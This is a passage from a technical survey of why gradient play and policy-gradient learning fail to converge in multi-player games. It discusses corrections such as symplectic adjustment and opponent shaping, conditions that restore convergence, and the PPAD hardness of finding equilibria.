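Player $i$ uses the rule $u_i = -K_iz$ and tries to minimize the sum over time of $z^\top Q_iz + R_iu_i^2$, which penalizes the state and the player's own effort. Its action in the game is $K_i$, a pair of numbers. Gradient play on $K_1$ and $K_2$ is a form of policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method in which a program adjusts its decision rule along the gradient of its expected reward.

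They fixed player 1's costs and varied player 2's weight $q$ on the second part of the state and cost of effort $r$. For each setting they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries between 0 and 1, and ran the whole experiment ten times. For each game they computed a Nash equilibrium and estimated the $4 \times 4$ Jacobian there to check whether the equilibrium was a saddle. In every setting at least 5% of the games had a saddle equilibrium, and in the worst settings about 25% did.

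These percentages come from one family of games, in which player 1's effort carried almost no penalty ($R_1 = 0.01$) and the players cared about different parts of the state. Other families could give quite different figures.

*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) showed that, although a player's cost is not convex in $K_i$, every stationary point at which the state stays under control is a Nash equilibrium if the starting states vary in every direction. So if the only equilibrium is a saddle of the gradient dynamics, gradient play fails to converge from almost every initial choice of the $K_i$.

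In two of the sampled games, gradient play started within 0.25 of the equilibrium with a step of 0.05, moved away, and ended in a cycle. The time averages of the strategies didn't match the equilibrium either, whereas in two-player games with two actions each, average payoffs do match those at equilibrium when play cycles. In one game the unstable eigenvalues were about $-0.01 \pm 0.08i$, so a deviation took on the order of a thousand rounds to double, and a short run could look like convergence.

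The 2019 paper also varied $b$, the first entry of $B_2$, and reported no saddles for $b$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ when $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$. This conflicts with its own finding of at least 5% saddles at $b = 0$ for all tested values of $q$ and $r$, so it is unclear whether that range is free of saddles.

### Correcting the rotation

Researchers have proposed changing the update itself. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) introduced symplectic gradient adjustment, and Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, developed it further. It uses $A$, the antisymmetric part of the game Jacobian, which makes play rotate. Players replace the game gradient $F$ with

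$$F + \lambda A^\top F, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

In the game $xy$, the added term is $\lambda(x, y)$. Subtracting it moves the players straight towards the equilibrium. When $\lambda = \eta$, the update is identical to the extragradient step.

The correction addresses only rotation. In the first example, the Jacobian is symmetric, so $A = 0$ and the players move away from the equilibrium exactly as before. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* gives a nearly identical example. In the second example, both eigenvalues of the corrected system are positive for every $\lambda > 0$, so with small steps the players still converge to the origin, where player 1 takes its worst action.

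Letcher and colleagues would not count the first case as a failure, because they argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for neural networks and other players with non-convex costs. If two players share the cost $xy$, the origin is a Nash equilibrium, but both can lower their cost without limit by moving in opposite directions. They aim instead for stable fixed points, where $F = 0$, the Jacobian is invertible and its symmetric part has no negative eigenvalue. Some of these points are not Nash equilibria, but Letcher and colleagues argue that a player who leaves one gains at first and then loses once the others respond. Mazumdar and colleagues regard attractors that are not Nash equilibria as artefacts of the learning rule, since a player who stopped following its gradient could do better.

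Which view is right depends on whether the other players will keep reacting. In the second example, player 1 gains by jumping from 0 to 1, and the gain lasts until player 2 responds. Player 1 could then jump to $-1$ and gain again.

The correction also requires private information. For two players with one number each, player 1's added term is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial F_1}{\partial y}\right)F_2,$$

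where $F_2$ is player 2's gradient. Player 1 must therefore know player 2's gradient and how that gradient responds to $x$. Take the fashion brand and its imitator, starting from zero output with $\lambda = 0.5$. The imitator's gradient is $-12$, which changes the brand's gradient from $-12$ to $-6$ and halves its first step. If the imitator had a secret production cost of 2 per unit, the brand's corrected gradient should be $-7$, which it couldn't work out from its own profits. The problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where each player already knows the other's cost.

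Even with this information, a player may not want to apply the correction. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* acknowledges that it may increase the player's own loss. For example, in the zero-sum game where player 1's loss is $xy$, player 1 can reduce its loss at $(1, -0.1)$ by raising $x$, but with $\lambda = 1$ the correction makes it lower $x$.

### Estimating the derivatives

Later work has reduced the computation the correction needs. Second derivatives are slow to compute for large neural networks, so the low-rank method estimates them from how the gradients changed in the last step. On a small network-training task, it reached losses comparable to the exact method's in less computing time.

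Foglia, Colao and Borzì (2026), in *MultiLRSGA*, extended this method to any number of players and proved that it converges at a geometric rate if the players start near a stable equilibrium with accurate enough estimates. Errors in the estimates add up across opponents, so with $h$ players the theorem requires $\eta\lambda(h-1)L < 1$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $F$ near the equilibrium.

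The paper's only test has three players and four variables. At its equilibrium, the symmetric part of the Jacobian is the identity matrix, so plain gradient play also converges, though with more oscillation. The test therefore provides little evidence about games where gradient play fails.

The estimates remove the need to compute second derivatives, but each player's step still combines the current gradients of all the others, which are private information. An engineer who trains all the networks on one computer has these gradients, but competing firms would have to report theirs to each other.

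### Anticipating the opponent's learning

Another family of corrections looks one learning step ahead. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, assumed that player 2 is about to take a gradient step of size $\alpha$. Player 1 then minimises $J_1(x, y - \alpha F_2(x,y))$ instead of $J_1(x,y)$. To first order, its gradient becomes

$$F_1 - \alpha\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial y}F_2 - \alpha\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial y}\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial x}.$$

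The middle term adjusts $x$ to player 2's expected next step. The last term, called shaping, changes $x$ to steer that step in player 1's favour. Of these two terms, Foerster and colleagues kept only shaping.

The middle term uses player 1's own cost and a forecast of player 2's next move, which can be player 2's last move, as in the optimistic step. The shaping term needs $\partial F_2/\partial x$, which depends on player 2's private cost function and which player 1 cannot determine from any single observed move.

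In early experiments, shaping led players to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to defect. When both players used shaping with exact derivatives, their choices matched tit-for-tat (copying the opponent's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary gradient learners. The shaping players' average reward per round was $-1.06$, where full cooperation gives $-1$ and full defection gives $-2$.

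Foerster and colleagues also tested players who had to infer the opponent's parameters from its behaviour, and found that this helped, but noticeably less than reading the parameters directly. In a game where players should leave coins of the other's colour alone, about 60% of the coins collected by the inferring players were of their own colour, compared with about 80% for players who could read each other's parameters. Players who did not try to shape the opponent's learning collected coins regardless of colour.

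Shaping can also move players away from an equilibrium. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, imagined two people on a tandem bicycle, facing opposite ways, with costs

$$J_1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad J_2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

Every point with $x + y = 1$ is a Nash equilibrium, where the two costs sum to 0. With both correction terms and $\alpha = 0.1$, the riders instead stop at $x + y = 4/3$, where the costs sum to 0.89. Each pedals harder because they expect the other to give way. *COLA* (2022) points out that the method assumes the opponent is an ordinary gradient learner, which is wrong when both players use it.

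Their remedy keeps the middle term and scales down the shaping term near stationary points and whenever it would reverse the direction of the step. They proved that play then converges to a stable fixed point if it starts nearby, and that it avoids saddles. In the first example, the middle term alone changes the eigenvalue of $-1$ to $-1 - 2\alpha$, so the players leave the equilibrium faster.

### What later methods need to know

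More recent shaping methods avoid the second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025. A player's advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. The method multiplies the player's own past advantages by the other player's current advantage, so a player who has done well so far favours actions that also benefit the other player. It works with more than two players and with large neural networks, but each player still needs an estimate of the others' advantages, and so of their payoffs.

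*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts methods that build the opponent's update into the player's own with a second group, in which a player learns to shape its opponents by observing how its actions affect their updates. In this second group, the player relies on experience of how its opponents learn instead of knowledge of their costs, so the opponents must keep learning while the player observes them.

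A third approach requires nothing from the opponent. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, confirmed that ordinary gradient descent fails in three simple games with continuous actions and pure equilibria. They added a penalty that keeps each player's strategy close to a reference strategy and, each time play settled, moved the reference to the new solution. Play then converged in all three games. A version for large games, trained by self-play on a single graphics processor, played poker about as well as Slumbot, a strong poker program.

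The guarantee for the moving reference covers only zero-sum games with costs convex in each player's own action, which are monotone. The two examples fall outside that class. Suppose each player's penalty is the squared distance between its action and its reference, which is strong enough for play to converge for any fixed reference. In the first example, each update of the reference doubles the gap between the players' actions, so they still leave the equilibrium. In the second, each update multiplies the eigenvalue-1 part of the displacement by 2/3, and the players still end up at the origin. The penalty stops the rotation without using private information, but the players still go where gradient play would take them.

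*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) shows that no update rule can guarantee convergence from every starting point in every game, so any guarantee has to depend on conditions that the game satisfies.

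## Conditions that restore convergence in non-monotone games (2020s)

Two earlier examples are useful tests for any condition meant to restore convergence. In the repelling game, with costs $\tfrac12x^2 + 2xy$ and $\tfrac12y^2 + 2xy$, play leaves the equilibrium at the origin. In the false-attractor game, where player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises $-\tfrac12x^2 + 2xy - \tfrac32y^2$, play settles at player 1's worst action.

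### Counting one player's errors more

Let the costs be $\tfrac12x^2 + 3xy$ and $\tfrac12y^2 - 0.1xy$. The game Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a step of 0.1, players at $(1,-1)$ move to $(1.2, -0.89)$. Their squared distance from the equilibrium at the origin rises from 2 to 2.23, so the game is not monotone. But the eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian are $1 \pm 0.55i$, so play still converges.

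The rise disappears if player 2's squared error counts 30 times as much as player 1's, since $x^2 + 30y^2$ falls from 31 to 25.2 in the same step. With these weights, the monotonicity sum is $(x^2 + 3xy) + 30(y^2 - 0.1xy)$, and the cross terms cancel to leave $x^2 + 30y^2$. The contraction proof for strongly monotone games then works with weighted distances in place of ordinary ones. Rosen's theorem already allowed such weights. They appear only in the proof, so the players take the same steps with or without them.

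When two players each choose one number and have quadratic costs, suitable weights exist exactly when both diagonal entries of the Jacobian and its determinant are positive. No such weights exist for the repelling game, because its determinant is $-3$, or for the false-attractor game, because player 1's diagonal entry is $-1$ and no positive weight changes its sign.

Small-Gain Nash, by Sharma, is a procedure for finding weights and a safe step size. It needs a lower bound $\mu_i$ on the curvature of player $i$'s cost in its own action, and an upper bound $L_{ij}$ on how fast player $i$'s gradient changes with player $j$'s action. For weights $w_i$ and a rate $\alpha$, it builds the matrix

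$$C_{ii} = 2w_i(\mu_i - \alpha), \qquad C_{ij} = -(w_iL_{ij} + w_jL_{ji}).$$

If all the eigenvalues of $C$ are positive, the weighted distance between two runs shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$. Gradient play then converges for any step size below $2\alpha/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the Lipschitz constant of the game gradient in the weighted distance.

For two players, such weights exist when $(\mu_1 - \alpha)(\mu_2 - \alpha) > L_{12}L_{21}$. In the example, $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 1$ and $L_{12}L_{21} = 0.3$, so $\alpha$ can be anything below 0.45. Since $\beta$ is about 1.14, the procedure guarantees convergence for steps below 0.70, while the eigenvalues allow steps up to 1.54. This bound is conservative because the procedure uses the sizes of the couplings but not their signs. Its guarantee must therefore also cover the game with $0.1$ in place of $-0.1$, where the slowest error shrinks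 at the rate 0.45.

Because the test ignores the signs of the couplings, it fails in some easy games. It certifies the two-firm Cournot market but not a market with three or more firms, although every such market is strongly monotone. It also fails for costs $\tfrac12x^2 + 4xy$ and $\tfrac12y^2 - 4xy$, where the product of the couplings is 16 and players who see each other's actions spiral in to equilibrium. In Sharma's example, with couplings of 10 and 0.05, weighting player 2 by 200 certifies a rate of 0.29 and step sizes below 0.20, although the true step-size limit is about 1.17. Earlier, *Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics* (Gokhale, Davydov and Bullo, 2023) gave a similar condition that also covers players who move towards their best replies.

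Someone with access to every cost function has to run the certification before play starts. They estimate the curvatures and couplings over a region of actions, search for weights, and compute the step size. Sharma's experiments checked only a sample of points in each region, so those certificates are strong numerical evidence rather than proofs. The method suits small or highly structured games more than large neural networks.

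A player can't run the test using only its own data, because half of the numbers describe the other players' costs. With two players, each would need to report only one ratio, its coupling divided by its curvature. Here the ratios are 3 and 0.1, and their product, 0.3, is below 1, so gradient play converges with small enough steps. Choosing the step size still requires knowing $\beta$.

Checking monotonicity can be hard even when every cost function is known. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) proves that the problem is strongly NP-hard for polynomial costs when at least one player's cost has degree 3 or more in that player's own action. The paper instead certifies monotonicity by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that the polynomial is never negative. For quadratic costs, the Jacobian is constant, so monotonicity can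 be checked by computing a few eigenvalues.

### Costs without false minima

A second approach relaxes convexity. A function $f$ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, or gradient dominance, if for some $\mu > 0$

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\left(f(x) - \min f\right) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Under this condition, the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum. For example, $x^2 + 3\sin^2x$ is not convex, but its slope is zero only at $x = 0$. With a single player, the condition is enough for gradient descent to converge at a geometric rate.

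Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, require the condition of each player's cost in its own action, whatever the others do:

$$\|\nabla_iJ_i(x)\|^2 \ge 2\mu_i\left(J_i(x) - \min_{y_i}J_i(y_i, x_{-i})\right).$$

Under this condition, every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium when actions can be any real numbers. This excludes the false-attractor game, but the repelling game satisfies the condition with $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 1$. Linear-quadratic games also satisfy it if the players' decision rules stay bounded and the starting states vary in every direction. Mazumdar and colleagues found that up to a quarter of sampled equilibria in these games repel gradient play.

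The condition doesn't determine the speed of convergence either. When two players share the cost $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ and a randomly chosen player moves in each round, play converges geometrically. Adding $e^{-1/(x_1 - x_2)^2}$ to the cost preserves the condition but makes convergence much slower.

Chao and Etesami's remedy is to measure progress by the total amount that players could gain by deviating,

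$$V(x) = \sum_i\left(J_i(x) - \min_{y_i}J_i(y_i, x_{-i})\right),$$

which is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. The derivative of $V$ with respect to player $i$'s action is its own gradient plus a remainder $R_i$, which reflects how its action changes what the others could gain. In each round, one player moves. If following their own gradients already lowers $V$ fast enough, the player uses only its own gradient. Otherwise it adds a multiple of $R_i$.

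In the repelling game at $(1,-1)$, player 1's own gradient is $-1$, so plain gradient play with a step of 0.1 moves it out to 1.1. The method multiplies the remainder, 2, by 1.5, which changes the direction from $-1$ to 2 and moves player 1 in to 0.8. Chao and Etesami proved that $V$ shrinks geometrically on average, except in a borderline region where they can guarantee only that it doesn't rise on average. That region vanishes as two settings of the method approach their limits. In a simulated game with a saddle equilibrium, the adapted method converged from every starting point they tried, and plain descent did not.

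The adapted method needs far more information than gradient play. To compute $R_i$, player $i$ must know how its action affects every other player's cost, both at the current actions and when that other player switches to its best reply. The method finds each best reply by letting one player run gradient descent while the others keep their actions fixed. The number of these inner steps doesn't depend on the final accuracy, but competing players have no reason to wait for each other, so the method suits a designer who computes an equilibrium on one machine.

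A player can check its own inequality if it knows its own cost function, since the others' actions enter only as fixed numbers. Seeing only its payoffs isn't enough, because the player then doesn't know the function's minimum. Even if every player confirms its own inequality, this rules out only false attractors.

### Quadratic costs with individual constraints

If costs are quadratic, the game gradient is linear, $F(x) = Hx + r$, and an equilibrium without constraints solves $Hx + r = 0$. Minimising $\|Hx + r\|^2$ is a convex problem whether or not the game is monotone. *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs* (Tatarenko and Hacker, 2025) extends this idea to games in which each player has its own linear constraints $A_ix = b_i$, which may involve the other players' actions. Methods for finding a variational equilibrium don't apply here because they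 require shared constraints.

Each player gets a price $\lambda_i$ for its own equations, and the group minimises

$$\sum_i\left(\|\nabla_iJ_i(x) + A_{ii}^\top\lambda_i\|^2 + \|A_ix - b_i\|^2\right),$$

where $A_{ii}$ is the part of $A_i$ that multiplies player $i$'s own action. If each cost is convex in its player's own action, this sum is zero exactly at the generalised Nash equilibria. It is the squared length of a linear expression, so it satisfies gradient dominance. Gradient descent therefore converges geometrically, and players can carry it out over a communication network.

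In the repelling game, the sum of squared gradients is $(x + 2y)^2 + (2x + y)^2$, which is twice the function $V$. Descending it with a step of 0.05 shrinks the difference $x - y$ by 10% per round, whereas gradient play makes the difference grow. But player 1's derivative is $2(x + 2y) + 4(2x + y)$, and the second term contains player 2's gradient and its sensitivity to $x$. The players are therefore cooperating to solve a system of equations rather than each following their own interest.

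Tatarenko and Hacker also gave a version for players who observe only their own costs and how far they are from satisfying their own equations. In each round, all the players move together to four nearby points.

1. The difference between the costs at the first two points gives the slope of a player's cost in a random direction.
2. The other two points give the slope at a slightly shifted position, so comparing the two squared slopes shows how the squared gradient changes.
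3. Each player sends two numbers to an aggregator, who adds them up and broadcasts the totals.

The expected value of the sum then falls like $1/t$, the best possible rate for methods that use only function values, and play converges to an equilibrium with probability 1. The players must synchronize their four trials, and the constant in their step size must exceed a threshold that depends on everyone's costs.

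The simulation accompanying the theorem is a weak test of it. Tatarenko and Hacker describe the game as non-monotone, but with the cost matrices as printed, the symmetric part of its Jacobian has only positive eigenvalues, which makes the game monotone. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

The method also can't handle inequality constraints, such as a factory's maximum output. The multiplier on such a constraint must be zero unless the constraint binds, and this either-or requirement makes the problem non-convex. In general, algorithms can guarantee only a stationary point of the resulting problem, which need not be an equilibrium.

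### Inequalities at the solution

Monotonicity compares every pair of points. To show that play converges to a particular point $x^*$, it is enough to compare other points with $x^*$:

$$\langle F(x), x - x^* \rangle > 0 \quad \text{for every allowed } x \ne x^*.$$

Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, call an equilibrium with this property globally variationally stable and show that it is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Every strictly monotone game has such an equilibrium. Under this inequality, a small enough gradient step from any other point brings the players closer to $x^*$.

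For example, let the costs be $\log(1 + x^2) + xy$ and $\log(1 + y^2) - xy$. The $xy$ terms cancel in the inner product with $x^* = (0,0)$, which leaves

$$\frac{2x^2}{1 + x^2} + \frac{2y^2}{1 + y^2}.$$

This is positive everywhere except at the origin. The game is not monotone, because player 1's cost curves downwards once $x$ exceeds 1. The inward pull never exceeds 4, but the rotation grows with distance from the origin, so with a fixed step of 0.1, players who start 20 units away spiral outwards. To converge, they need bounded actions and steps that shrink over time.

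Choosing a step size usually requires knowing a constant that no single player knows. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) removed this requirement for optimistic methods in variationally stable games where each player's cost is convex in its own action. Each player shrinks its step according to how much its own successive gradients have varied, and the steps eventually settle at values that suit the game. Players still have to assume that the game is variationally stable.

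The Minty condition requires only that some $x^*$ satisfy the inequality with $\ge$ in place of $>$. The game $xy$ satisfies it, so gradient play can still spiral outwards under this condition, but the extragradient method converges. Every monotone game with an equilibrium satisfies the condition, as do some non-monotone games. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) shows that harmonic games satisfy it once each player has a suitable weight.

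Under the Minty condition, known gradient methods need a number of steps that grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$ to reach accuracy $\epsilon$. Anagnostides and colleagues gave an algorithm whose running time grows only with a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains every point satisfying the Minty inequality, and tests whether the centre is approximately stationary. If not, it takes a gradient step from the centre and uses the gradient at the new point to define a cut that excludes the centre by a margin. Without the extra step, the cuts are too weak and the algorithm can fail, just as gradient play fails where extragradient succeeds. Because the algorithm needs the game gradient at arbitrary points, it is a method for computing an equilibrium rather than a rule players could follow during play.

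### Testing the Minty condition from data

Every observed joint action $x$, together with its gradients, rules out some candidates for $x^*$. In the repelling game, the gradients at $(1,-1)$ are $-1$ and $1$, so the Minty inequality requires $x^* - y^* \ge 2$. At $(-1,1)$ it requires $y^* - x^* \ge 2$. No point satisfies both, so two observations are enough to prove that the condition fails, although no finite set of observations can prove that it holds. Players must pool their gradients to test the condition, because the inequality sums contributions from all of them.

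The same two points show what a failure of the Minty condition means for the players. Suppose both actions lie between $-1$ and 1, and a public coin toss tells the players to play $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. Each player has a cost of $-1.5$ if both follow the coin, while a player who ignores it and always plays the same $x$ has an average cost of $\tfrac12x^2$. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the condition fails exactly when there is a joint randomisation like this, from which the players would lose in total by deviating to fixed actions. When their algorithm does not find an approximate stationary point, it returns such a randomisation.

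Deciding whether the condition holds is coNP-complete, even for two players whose costs are convex in their own actions, so no efficient general test exists unless P equals NP. For games given as a full table of payoffs, the condition can be checked in polynomial time.

### How far the inequality can fail

The weak Minty condition lets the inner product be negative, by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient:

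$$\langle F(x), x - x^* \rangle \ge -\rho\|F(x)\|^2.$$

Extragradient can still converge if its tentative step is long and its real step short. Let $\hat x = x - \gamma F(x)$ be the tentative point. If $\gamma \le 1/L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $F$, the condition at $\hat x$ gives

$$\langle F(\hat x), x - x^* \rangle \ge \left(\frac{\gamma}{2} - \rho\right)\|F(\hat x)\|^2.$$

The tentative step contributes $\gamma/2$ and the violation subtracts $\rho$, so $\gamma$ must lie between $2\rho$ and $1/L$, which is possible only if $\rho < 1/(2L)$. A real step shorter than $\gamma - 2\rho$ then brings the players closer to $x^*$.

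Jordan's three-player ring lies exactly on this limit, with $L = 1$ and $\rho = \tfrac12$. Extragradient fails there for every choice of the two step sizes, because the error in which all three players deviate in the same direction shrinks only if $\gamma < 1$, while the spiraling error shrinks only if $\gamma > 1$.

*Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a method that reuses the previous gradient, as the optimistic step does, and the result allows noisy gradients. The smallest expected squared gradient over $K$ rounds falls like $1/K$, but in each round the players must average a number of noisy gradients proportional to $K$. If the gradients can change faster where they are larger, *Extragradient Method for $(L_0, L_1)$-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems* (2025) guarantees convergence only from starting points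 close enough to the solution.

These methods can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. With costs $-0.05x^2 + xy$ and $-0.05y^2 - xy$, the weak Minty condition holds at the origin with $\rho$ about 0.1. Gradient play spirals away from the origin, while extragradient with suitable steps converges to it, even though each player's action there is the worst response to the other's. Excluding such points still requires convexity or gradient dominance in each player's own action.

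### Games with changing state

In a Markov game, each player chooses a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A player's total cost is the expected sum of its costs over time, with later costs discounted. Independent policy gradient is gradient play on these policies. A player's total cost is generally not convex in its policy, because the policy also affects which states come up later.

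Without further structure, the convergence guarantees are local. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) proves convergence for players who start near an equilibrium that satisfies a local form of variational stability. According to the paper, the restriction to nearby starting points can't be removed in general, even when there is only one state.

Global guarantees exist if the game has a potential $\Phi$, a function of all the players' policies, as it does in the simplest case, where all players have the same costs. Independent policy gradient then descends $\Phi$, even though no player knows $\Phi$. According to *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022), players with exact gradients need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds to reach a point where no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only their own policy.

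Exact potentials are rare, so later work allows approximate ones. In a Markov $\alpha$-potential game, when one player changes its policy, the change in its cost may differ from the change in the potential $\Phi$ by up to $\alpha$. Any such policy change that lowers the player's cost by more than $\alpha$ therefore also lowers $\Phi$, so at a minimum of $\Phi$ no player acting alone can lower its cost by more than $\alpha$. *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* (2024) uses a related definition and proves that decentralised learning approaches a neighbourhood of equilibrium that shrinks as the approximation improves.

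Every Markov game with bounded costs meets the definition for some $\alpha$, since even a constant $\Phi$ qualifies if $\alpha$ is large enough. So the size of $\alpha$ matters, and the loop test for potentials gives a lower bound on it. For the fashion brand and its imitator, the gains around the one-unit loop sum to 2, so any $\Phi$ misstates the gain from at least one of the four moves by 0.5 or more. Around a loop in which each player moves 6 units, the gains sum to 72, so $\alpha$ is at least 18, about three times the brand's equilibrium profit. The approximation is not useful for that market, where play converges for a different reason. As with the Minty condition, pooled data can show that a claimed $\alpha$ is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough.

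A designer can also search for a good $\Phi$. *NePPO* (2026) learns one and uses it to find an approximate equilibrium. Its $\Phi$ has to match the players' changes in payoff only for deviations from one reference policy. Some games without a potential meet this condition exactly. But fitting $\Phi$ requires knowing every player's payoffs.

### Learning from own costs in Markov games

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) analyses players who see only the state, their own actions and their own realised costs. The players use a form of policy gradient suited to probabilities. The error is the largest gain any player could make by deviating, averaged over all rounds up to $T$.

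- If players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the average gap falls like $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithms.
- If they update after every single cost, it falls like $T^{-2/15}$.

With constants also ignored, this part of the error falls to 0.01 after $10^8$ rounds in the first case and $10^{15}$ in the second. Other error terms never shrink, and they depend on $\alpha$, on any bias in the players' estimates, and on how much one player's action can change the probabilities of the next state. That influence is small when each player is one of many. Etesami applies the result to users who send jobs to shared machines and learn from their own delays. There, the permanent error vanishes as the effect of users' choices on the machines' future states goes to zero.

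The theorem also assumes that play visits every state regularly as long as every action keeps some minimum probability. A player can count its own visits to each state, but it can't observe $\alpha$ or the other players' influence on the state. So the players could follow the rule without knowing how far from equilibrium they will end up.

Convergence can also be proved for some zero-sum games. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) covers two-player games in which costs can be a convex function of how often each state and action occur. It proves that two policy gradient methods with a simple form of regularisation reach an approximate equilibrium. Each player uses an inexact estimate of its own gradient and doesn't reveal its policy.

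In some Markov games, each player has its own state that only its actions affect, such as the charge in its battery, and the players interact only through their payoffs. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, describes each policy by how often it leads to each state and action in the long run. A player's average payoff is linear in these frequencies, so the Markov game becomes an ordinary game with continuous actions. The players don't know in advance how their own states evolve and learn this as they play.

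For arbitrary payoffs, each player's average regret falls like $T^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithms, which gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium. If the game of frequencies is also globally variationally stable and the step sizes shrink, the policies themselves converge to the unique approximate equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. Etesami gives no rate for this convergence. Each player can estimate its own regret against any fixed policy from its own data, but the guarantee that its policy will converge depends on an inequality that sums over all players' payoffs.

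## Computational limits on finding equilibria by gradients (2021 onwards)

Every convergence guarantee for gradient play requires the game to meet some condition, such as monotonicity or having a potential. Since 2021, complexity theorists have shown why a general guarantee is hard to find. In some two-player zero-sum games, even reaching a stationary point takes a number of gradient evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

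### Problems that always have a solution

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size, and P is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve. Theorists usually argue that a problem lies outside P by showing that it is NP-hard. But NP-hard problems typically involve deciding whether a solution exists, and by Nash's theorem, an equilibrium always exists. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems like this, whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find.

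The model problem is End-of-the-Line. Arrows link strings of $N$ bits into paths and loops, with at most one arrow into each string and one out. Given a string, two circuits compute the next string and the previous one. The string of all zeros starts a path, and the task is to find another endpoint, which must exist because every path that starts also ends. Following the path always works, but with 100-bit strings it may contain about $10^{30}$ strings, which would take 40 trillion years to follow at a billion strings per second.

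PPAD consists of the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm can translate End-of-the-Line into it, so a fast method for that problem would solve everything in PPAD quickly. It is PPAD-complete if both translations exist. Finding a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-complete.

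Brouwer's theorem connects gradient play to equilibria. It states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. One step of gradient play is such a map when the allowed sets have these properties, and its fixed points are the stationary points. Farina (2024), in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)*, points out that no known proof of Nash's theorem avoids Brouwer's.

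A PPAD-hardness proof rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and PPAD differ, which nobody has proved. Cryptography gives one reason to believe they do. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive the hardness of PPAD from assumptions about problems such as learning with errors, on which some modern encryption relies.

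### Two players who must stay close together

Let player 1 choose $x$ to minimise $f(x,y)$ and player 2 choose $y$ to maximise it, where each action is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The function $f$ is smooth but need not be convex in $x$ or concave in $y$. The players look for an $\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point, where

$$\langle \nabla_x f, x - x' \rangle \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \langle \nabla_y f, y' - y \rangle \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all allowed } x', y'.$$

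This is a modest goal. The origin in the false-attractor game meets it, although player 1's action there is its worst.

A single player can reach the same goal easily. Suppose its cost lies between 0 and 1, its gradient has Lipschitz constant 1, and its actions are unconstrained. With a step size of 1, each gradient step from a point where the gradient is longer than $\varepsilon$ lowers the cost by at least $\varepsilon^2/2$. The player can therefore take at most $2/\varepsilon^2$ such steps, or 20,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, however many variables there are. The argument fails with two players because neither player's cost has to fall when both move.

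Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that an approximate stationary point always exists and that finding one is in PPAD. They also proved that it is PPAD-hard if the players' choices constrain each other, for example if $x$ and $y$ must stay close together. As Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, explain, proofs of this kind use the function

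$$f(x,y) = \langle F(x), x - y \rangle.$$

When $x$ and $y$ are close, player 1's gradient is approximately $F(x)$ and player 2's best direction is $-F(x)$. Both therefore move along $-F(x)$, as in gradient play for another game whose game gradient is $F$. They can stop only near a stationary point of that game, and finding one is PPAD-hard even when $F$ is linear.

The function in this proof is linear in $y$, so known methods would find a suitable solution with polynomially many gradients if player 2 could choose freely. The problem is therefore hard because of the constraint that ties the players together. For five years, nobody knew whether it was still hard for other functions without that constraint.

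### Why imitation fails

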